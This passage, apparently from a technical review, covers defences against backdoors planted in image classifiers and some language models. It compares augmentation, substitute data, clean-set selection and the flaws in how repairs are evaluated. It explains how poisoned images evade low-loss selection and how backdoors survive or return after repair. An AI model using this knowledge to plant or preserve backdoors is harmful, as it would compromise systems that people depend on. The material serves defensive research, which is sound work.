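Karim and colleagues didn't test MixUp with all the weights, but they did add strong augmentation to two other repairs. With FT-SAM, the average ASR over four attacks fell only from 3.7% to 3.1%, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. With a method that finds and prunes the backdoor's neurons, the ASR fell from 9.0% to 4.7%, and accuracy fell by four points. Augmentation adds little to a repair that already works well, and it lowers accuracy.

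The choice of augmentation made a large difference when only the masks could change. Each cell in the table gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Augmentation used with the masks | BadNets | SIG | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 100%, 92.0% | 100%, 88.6% | 100%, 94.1% |
| MixUp | 1.7%, 90.8% | 0.1%, 87.2% | 0.3%, 93.2% |
| CutMix | 7.4%, 87.0% | 6.3%, 86.2% | 99.6%, 92.6% |
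| AugMix | 6.1%, 87.9% | 5.2%, 86.6% | 100%, 92.7% |
| Cutout | 5.3%, 87.5% | 5.3%, 85.4% | 100%, 92.7% |
| RandAugment | 35.4%, 62.0% | 4.8%, 82.4% | 58.5%, 80.7% |
| Adversarial changes | 5.9%, 76.3% | 4.2%, 71.2% | 8.6%, 79.0% |

Cutout erases part of each image, AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image, and RandAugment, as used here, applies four random transformations to each image. The adversarial changes are small alterations computed to mislead the model.

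Only MixUp removed the blended backdoor without a large loss of accuracy, probably because it alters images in the same way as the attack. The attacker overlays a fixed picture on each image, and MixUp overlays another clean image. Cutout and CutMix leave most of the image untouched, so they never show the model a faint overlay. MixUp's lead in this table may therefore depend on which attacks were tested, especially the blended one.

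### Synthetic images and outside photographs

Instead of altering clean images, a defender could generate new ones or collect them elsewhere. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compare such sources at a fixed size, 5% of the training data. For CIFAR-10 they used:

- clean images from the model's own training data, chosen with perfect knowledge of which ones were poisoned;
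- reserved images from the same dataset that the model had never seen;
- images with altered brightness;
- synthetic images from generative models;
- external images, which they selected from ImageNet and shrank to the right size.

The model's own training images preserved accuracy best with every repair method, but they sometimes failed to remove the backdoor. This was clearest when Wei and colleagues used plain fine-tuning against the blended trigger. Less familiar images worked better there, probably because the model fits them less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. That agrees with the earlier finding that fine-tuning fails when the gradients are tiny. But where familiar images already worked, unfamiliar ones sometimes made the ASR more variable.

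The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. "Calibrated" refers to a remedy that Wei and colleagues propose for mismatched data.

| Source | Plain fine-tuning | Calibrated | FT-SAM | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.7%, 1.9% | 89.1%, 1.5% | 90.2%, 1.2% | 90.3%, 1.6% |
| Altered brightness | 88.2%, 1.6% | 88.6%, 1.5% | 89.7%, 1.6% | 89.9%, 1.7% |
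| Synthetic | 86.2%, 3.2% | 87.6%, 1.7% | 87.8%, 0.8% | 90.0%, 1.6% |
| External | 76.4%, 1.7% | 85.1%, 1.1% | 79.7%, 0.8% | 87.0%, 1.3% |

Every data source removed this backdoor, so the choice affected only accuracy. Compared with reserved images, synthetic images lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points and external photographs by 10 to 12. Methods that change fewer weights lost less accuracy; ANP, a pruning method, lost about six points with external images.

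Synthetic images did far worse on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Wei and colleagues used FT-SAM to fine-tune three backdoored models on synthetic images. The attack success rate was below 2% for all three, but clean accuracy was only 15% to 22%.

Their remedy, Guided Input Calibration, adjusts each image before the repair so that it looks more familiar to the model. It searches for a transformation $g$ that lowers the backdoored model's own loss:

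$$\min_g \sum_i L\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert g(x_i) - x_i\rVert \le \delta.$$

In the experiments, $g$ adds a separate pattern to each image and changes no pixel value by more than 0.1. With external images and FT-SAM, calibration raised average clean accuracy over six attacks from 82.0% to 88.5%, while the average ASR rose only from 3.0% to 3.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, calibration raised accuracy to between 40% and 45%.

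Using a backdoored model as the guide is risky because the trigger is one of the features that raise its score for the target class. In the two-weight model, calibrating a speed-limit sign would give $t$ a small positive value. Fine-tuning on that sign with the label "speed limit" would then push $b$ further below zero and strengthen the backdoor. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change for this reason, and report that calibrated images don't look like poisoned ones. For BadNets, calibration raised the ASR in 15 of 24 comparisons, but never by more than one point.

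Even the external images were related to the task, since they came with CIFAR-10's labels. Less closely related data gave mixed results in the speech and rain-removal experiments.

### Clean examples from the poisoned data

A developer who trained on untrusted data still has that data, and most of it is clean. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, try to pick out the clean part automatically:

1. They compute a loss for every training image, using the backdoored model, and keep the images with the lowest loss in each class. For CIFAR-10 that means 250 per class, or 2,500 in total.
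2. They use these images to set an upper limit on the output of each neuron, on the theory that triggers cause unusually high outputs.
3. They fine-tune only the final classification layer, and train it to give the same answer for an image and an augmented copy with altered brightness, contrast or orientation.

On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%, this lowered the ASR from at least 94% to between 6.6% and 8.9% for three attacks. Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. On CIFAR-100 the ASR fell below 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points. The model already fits the images with the lowest loss best, so training on them may not help it much with the rest.

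A low loss also doesn't reliably show that an image is clean. In the two-weight model, a stickered stop sign labeled "speed limit" has a loss of 0.05, while a genuine speed-limit sign has a loss of 0.13, so choosing the images with the lowest losses would select the poisoned signs first. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Sift*, note that poisoned images have lower losses in most backdoor attacks. If every image that PAD-FT chose for the target class were poisoned, those images would make up 10% of its supposedly clean set.

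Even a few poisoned images in the clean set can ruin a repair. Zeng and colleagues tested two repair methods with a clean set of 1,000 traffic-sign images, after replacing a few of them with poisoned ones. The attack success rate (ASR) was 97.4% before any repair.

| Repair | ASR, all 1,000 clean | ASR, some poisoned | Poisoned signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 |
| I-BAU | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 |

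Both methods add a reconstructed trigger to some of the clean signs and train the model to classify them correctly. A poisoned sign instead trains the model to misclassify signs with the trigger. I-BAU adds its trigger to fewer signs, so a handful of poisoned signs can outweigh the correctly labeled ones.

PAD-FT's low ASRs suggest either that its selected images were cleaner than this argument implies, or that clipping neurons and retraining one layer is less sensitive to poisoned images. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the selected images were poisoned. When they enlarged the selection, the ASR first fell and then rose, which they attribute to poisoned images entering the set.

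Checking images by eye isn't fully reliable either. Participants in Zeng and colleagues' tests were good at spotting wrong labels, though they missed some. When the attacker had altered the image faintly and left the label correct, people did little better than chance. Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. A model trained only on clean signs hasn't learned to label a stickered stop sign as a speed limit, so a poisoned example with that label gets a high loss. The method selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks. It needs the original training data, though, which a company that downloaded a finished model won't have.

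Untrusted data are especially a problem for models that link images with text. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet, where anyone can post a poisoned pair. Even the smaller clean sets that worked in *Perturb and Recover* held too many pairs for most defenders to check by hand. Augmentation also needs care, because each altered image or caption must still match its partner.

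### Repairs without any data

Some methods use only the model's weights and no data. In the two-weight model, such a method might identify $b$ as suspicious because it is two and a half times as large as $a$, and shrinking it would work. Zhu and colleagues found that backdoor neurons in real networks tend to have large weights, which gives the idea some support. But an attacker could spread the backdoor over many small weights, and a large weight may be essential to ordinary classification. Wei and colleagues describe data-free methods as effective against certain attacks but often limited with other kinds of model or more sophisticated triggers.

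### Checking the result

A defender who repairs a model without clean data still has to test whether the repaired model works. Altered copies of images add little to such a test. If the owner of a sign classifier tests it on 40 altered copies of each of 100 signs, the 4,000 images measure accuracy less precisely than 4,000 different signs would, because a model that misclassifies one sign will probably misclassify many of its copies. Synthetic and external images measure accuracy on a different kind of image from those the model has to classify in use. Images from the original training set overstate the model's accuracy, since it has already learned their labels.

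| Substitute | Weakening the backdoor | Preserving clean accuracy | Measuring clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented copies | Good, if they vary what the trigger changes | Partial | Poor |
| Synthetic images | Good in most tests | Good on CIFAR-10, very poor on Tiny ImageNet | Poor |
| External images of the same classes | Good in most tests | Poor, better after calibration | Rough |
| Images selected from the poisoned data | Uncertain, depends on their purity | Partial | Too optimistic |
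| No data | Effective against some attacks | Uncertain | Impossible |

A defender with only a few dozen trusted images might therefore do better to keep some for testing and use substitute data for part of the repair.

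## How far can reported repairs be trusted?

Defenders have to rely on other people's experiments when choosing a repair, because measuring ASR or recovery accuracy requires the trigger, which they don't have. Researchers can unintentionally run these experiments in ways that make a repair look better than it is. For example, the way they train the backdoored model can make a defence appear to improve the model.

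### How a weak repair can look strong

The ASR can fall because the repair has ruined the model. A classifier that assigns every image to one non-target class, for example, has an ASR of zero. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and reports about 3,000 new experiments. Two of the defences tested, I-BAU and Trap and Replace, had some of the steadiest ASRs across three datasets, but on ImageNet both reduced clean accuracy almost to zero. Measuring clean accuracy reveals this problem, but only 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported it. Some of these papers' defences only detect backdoors, so other measures may suit them better. Errors confined to triggered images are harder to notice because they show up only in recovery accuracy.

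Researchers can also choose settings that a real defender couldn't. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found an example in *BackdoorBench*'s version of the pruning method ANP. It tries several pruning thresholds, measures the ASR for each on triggered test images, and keeps the threshold with the lowest ASR that doesn't reduce clean accuracy by more than a tenth. With this rule, ANP removed the BadNets backdoor from all 11 models. When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold from clean accuracy alone in their own set-up, ANP removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger could use only the second rule. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava likewise picked ConFoc's best models after seeing the results, and Qiu and colleagues chose DeepSweep's functions using 200 triggered images per attack.

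A single run is weak evidence because ASR can vary widely between runs. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against the same attack. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. The attack can also fail. Xu and colleagues planted the WaNet backdoor 11 times, and in three cases the ASR was only between 37% and 75% before any defence, although clean accuracy looked normal. A researcher who had trained only one of those three models might have credited the defence with removing a backdoor that never fully formed.

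Success against one attack may be very weak evidence of success against others. Xu and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it left an attack success rate of 5% or less. Plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation met this standard in all 33 attempts against the BadNets patch, but in only 1 of 69 against the blended trigger and three others that affect the whole image.

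Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed used about three datasets and between one and five attacks. Over 73% tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. BadNets and the blended trigger were the most common attacks, and none of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

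For each paper, Abad and colleagues recorded whether a defence needed clean data, but not clean-set size or repeated runs. Xu and colleagues checked clean-set sizes in a much smaller sample, the six papers behind the defences and the rating they used. Three of these papers varied the size, two used a single size, and one didn't give it.

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 defences against eight attacks, using 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. They drew ten random clean sets of each size and measured recovery accuracy as well as attack success rate. After 122,236 experiments, they concluded that most newer defences were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. They didn't vary the number of augmentation styles.

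### Comparing the model with a twin

Papers usually report the harm a repair does as the drop in clean accuracy from the backdoored model to the repaired one. But pruning or retraining can make any model less accurate, even one without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues therefore train a twin for each backdoored model, using the same recipe and random seed but no poisoned data, and apply the same defence to both. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted to find the weight of its contents.

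(*BackdoorBench* doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so its twins saw up to ten poisoned images among 50,000. Xu and colleagues rejected any twin with an ASR above 5%. For the blended trigger, ten images were enough to raise the ASR to between 11% and 16%, so they used one.)

Let $Q$ be clean accuracy, $P$ the poisoned model, $T$ its twin, and $P'$ and $T'$ the same two models after the defence. Then

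$$\underbrace{Q(P)-Q(P')}_{\text{reported cost}} \;=\; \underbrace{Q(T)-Q(T')}_{\text{tare}} \;+\; \text{the amount added by poisoning}.$$

The table gives an example of this for Neural Attention Distillation against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over 11 pairs of models. The accuracies are calculated from the published differences.

| | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.65% | 89.55% | 2.10 |
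| Twin | 93.71% | 93.38% | 0.33 |
| Difference | 2.06 | 3.83 | 1.77 |

A paper would normally report that the defence causes a loss of 2.10 points. Applying it to a model with no backdoor causes a loss of 0.33 points, and the other 1.77 appear only when the model is poisoned.

Other defences can lower the twin's accuracy by more than the poisoned model's. SAU, which trains the model to withstand small image changes that mislead it, lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70, so poisoning apparently added −1.31 points to the loss. The twin lost more because it started two points higher and the two models ended close together, at about 90.3% for the poisoned model and 91.0% for the twin. The negative figure is therefore not evidence that removing a backdoor improves accuracy.

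The amount added by poisoning therefore doesn't measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They showed the problem with models that had no backdoor but were less accurate for other reasons. Some had trained on wrong labels and others on too few images, and both kinds started about 1.2 points below their twins. Removing a backdoor couldn't have lowered their accuracy, so the correct result was zero for both. The same calculation instead gave −0.65 points for the models with wrong labels and +0.25 for those with too few images, though the second figure is within the margin of error. A difference in starting accuracy can therefore distort the result, and the direction depends on what caused the difference.

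The tare doesn't have this problem, because it involves only the twin. For seven of the eight defences that Xu and colleagues tested against BadNets, it ranged from 0.13 points for plain fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU. The eighth, ABL, which retrains the model and then makes it unlearn suspicious examples, ruined the accuracy of most of its twins. ANP's tare was 2.49 points with its original threshold rule, which uses ASR, and 6.44 with a rule that doesn't. The original rule barely prunes a model without a backdoor, so the lower figure understates how much accuracy a defender who doesn't know the trigger can lose by using ANP.

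Training a twin requires knowing which examples are poisoned. When a defence gives similar results from run to run, researchers can instead use any clean model trained with the same recipe. For plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, Neural Attention Distillation and SAU, this substitution introduced an average error of between 0.12 and 0.68 points. The substitute is therefore too imprecise to measure a tare as small as fine-tuning's 0.13 points, but it can detect a tare of two or three points.

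### Why some defences seemed to improve accuracy

The learning rate usually starts high and falls during training. For most attacks, *BackdoorBench* lowers it gradually over 100 passes. For WaNet, input-aware and a third attack called BPP, its schedule first cuts the rate after 100 passes and again after 200, 300 and 400, but training stops at 100, so the rate never falls. The attacks' original code uses the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes, and *BackdoorBench* shortened the runs without adjusting the schedule.

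These backdoored models are therefore undertrained. In 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at poisoning rates up to 5%, the three attacks produced the three least accurate models before any defence. Fine-tuning then supplies some of the missing training, so the accuracy gain looks like a benefit of the repair.

To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows results for the twins, with the drop in accuracy averaged over plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation. A negative drop is a gain.

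| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin before defence | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original | Never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, swapped | Falls | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets, original | Falls | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets, swapped | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

In 131 of 132 results, whether the repair raised or lowered accuracy on clean data depended on the learning-rate schedule used in the original training, not on the attack. The three defences removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 attempts when the learning rate had fallen during that training, but in only 15 of 33 when it hadn't.

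Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that cite *BackdoorBench* and propose defences, and found two whose claims of no loss in accuracy depend on the undertrained models. One proposes TSBD, which appeared to raise average clean accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70%. In Xu and colleagues' tests on twins made with the WaNet recipe, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points under the original schedule but lowered it by 2.59 points under the corrected one. The other defence, CGD, raised the twins' accuracy by 2.43 points under the original schedule but lowered it by 0.41 points under the corrected one.

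Zhu and colleagues reported that FT-SAM raised accuracy by 0.86 points on average. The schedule may also explain part of this gain, since their tests included WaNet and the input-aware attack. In the swap experiment, FT-SAM raised the WaNet twins' accuracy by 2.14 points under the original schedule but lowered it by 1.09 points under the corrected one.

The defence effectiveness rating hides the problem because it treats any gain in clean accuracy as zero change. Rankings of defences against a single attack are mostly reliable, since every defence starts from the same model, but claims of improved accuracy and averages over several attacks are not.

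### The cost depends on the clean set

Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the clean set, using ten pairs of CIFAR-10 models, each with a BadNets backdoor in one of the two. They tested plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning, which here removed the least active 30% of the channels in each large layer. The table gives the tare and the amount added by poisoning, both in percentage points, followed by the number of successful removals. (One fine-pruning run didn't finish at three of the sizes.)

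| Clean set | Images | Fine-pruning: tare | Added | Removed | Fine-tuning: tare | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.79 | +0.01 | 9/10 | 0.28 | +0.31 | 0/10 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.17 | +0.10 | 9/9 | 0.97 | +0.19 | 1/10 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.72 | −0.09 | 9/9 | 1.06 | −0.02 | 1/10 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1.21 | −0.17 | 10/10 | 0.72 | −0.03 | 6/10 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.28 | −0.33 | 9/9 | −0.08 | −0.31 | 10/10 |

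Fine-pruning a model without a backdoor lowered its accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Poisoning changed this loss by no more than 0.4 points at any amount of data. Nearly all of the change in the loss therefore came from the effect fine-pruning has on any model, backdoored or not.

This makes it hard to compare papers that use clean sets of different sizes. Suppose one group tests fine-pruning with 1% of the data and another tests a new method with 10%. The new method could appear to lose two points less accuracy even if the two methods were identical. That is a large difference in this field, since the headline results in the five defence papers that Xu and colleagues examined range from a gain of 0.86 points to a loss of 3.6.

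Every repair made ten passes over the clean set, so the largest set allowed about 100 times as many updates as the smallest. Xu and colleagues think this explains why plain fine-tuning harms the model more at first, and then less, as the clean set grows. With more images, the model trains for longer and moves further from its starting point, but the clean set also resembles the original training data more closely. The extra updates may also explain why fine-tuning on 50,000 images removed the backdoor from every model, while fine-tuning on 500 removed it from none.

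The trend may not hold for other kinds of model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on between 250 and 4,000 clean examples. The tare ranged from 7.5 to 14.4 points and showed no trend, though they used only one pair of models and some of the training runs were unstable.

Augmentation experiments need the same control. Zhang and colleagues found that four text augmentations restored 18 to 19 points of the clean accuracy that BERT had lost in fine-tuning. Without a never-backdoored BERT model to compare against, we can't tell whether either the loss or the recovery was related to the backdoor. The same applies to the traffic-sign models of Iwahana and colleagues, whose accuracy fell to 70.2% after a repair with 392 signs.

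### Easy and hard versions of the same backdoor

Two groups can correctly apply the same repair to the same attack and still disagree about whether it works. Xu and colleagues used the BadNets patch to backdoor 11 models with *BackdoorBench* and eight with their own software, then fine-tuned all of them for 100 passes over 5% of the training data at a learning rate of 0.01. The average ASR afterwards was 1.5% for the *BackdoorBench* models and 36.9% for their own.

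*BackdoorBench* planted the backdoor in 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, whereas Xu and colleagues used 40 passes at 0.1. When they switched to 100 passes at 0.01 in their own software, fine-tuning left an ASR of only 2.0%. Changing only the learning rate left 13.2%. Each test used just three models, so they don't attribute the difference to a single cause. But how the backdoored model was trained clearly matters, and it may help explain why plain fine-tuning left BadNets with an ASR below 2% in two of the papers compared earlier and 87.8% in the third.

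A low ASR may not last, even if it was measured correctly. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that current repairs often leave part of the backdoor in the model, and that the attack can return quickly.

### An experiment on clean data and styles

The experiment outlined earlier, with 20 combinations of clean-set size (50 to 3,200 images) and number of styles (zero to eight), would show whether styles can make up for a small clean set. Let $R(n,k)$ be the recovery accuracy with $n$ clean images and $k$ styles. The main result would be

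$$\big[R(50,4)-R(50,0)\big]-\big[R(3200,4)-R(3200,0)\big],$$

which is the benefit of four styles with the smallest clean set minus their benefit with the largest. A positive value would mean that styles help more when clean data are scarce.

This difference combines four averages, so it needs more runs than a comparison of two averages. If recovery accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the five runs per combination suggested earlier would give a standard error of $3\sqrt{4/5} \approx 2.7$ points. ConFoc's average gain from styles was about five points larger with the smallest clean sets than with the largest, and five runs per combination could easily miss a difference of that size. Ten runs per combination would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

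Several other choices would affect what the results mean:

- **Updates.** Besides making equal numbers of updates, all the runs with styles should have the same share of unaltered images in each batch. The runs without styles would fill the rest of the batch with repeated originals. Because each style gets fewer copies as the number of styles grows, a few longer runs should check whether eight styles just need more time.
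- **Styles.** Each run should draw its styles at random from a varied pool of colour, texture and geometric changes. If every run added them in the same order, one very effective style could make it look as though the number of styles mattered.
- **Seeds.** Each of the ten runs should start from a newly trained backdoored model and use a new random clean set. The researchers should first check that the backdoor works.
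- **Triggers.** The researchers could tune the repair on a patch and a blended trigger, fix all the settings, and then test it on triggers that played no part in the tuning, such as a warp, a colour shift and an input-specific pattern. At least one of these should usually survive plain fine-tuning.
- **Control.** Every backdoored model should have a twin without the poison that goes through the same 20 repairs.

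The twins would also help separate the two explanations for ConFoc's gains on faces. If styles improve a twin's accuracy on triggered images as much as the backdoored model's, the styles probably just made both models more tolerant of distortion. A larger improvement in the backdoored model would suggest that the styles also weakened the backdoor.

Repairing both models in each of ten pairs with all 20 combinations takes 400 repairs per attack, or 2,000 for five attacks. That is less than 2% of the number of experiments Dunnett and colleagues ran for their 2024 survey.
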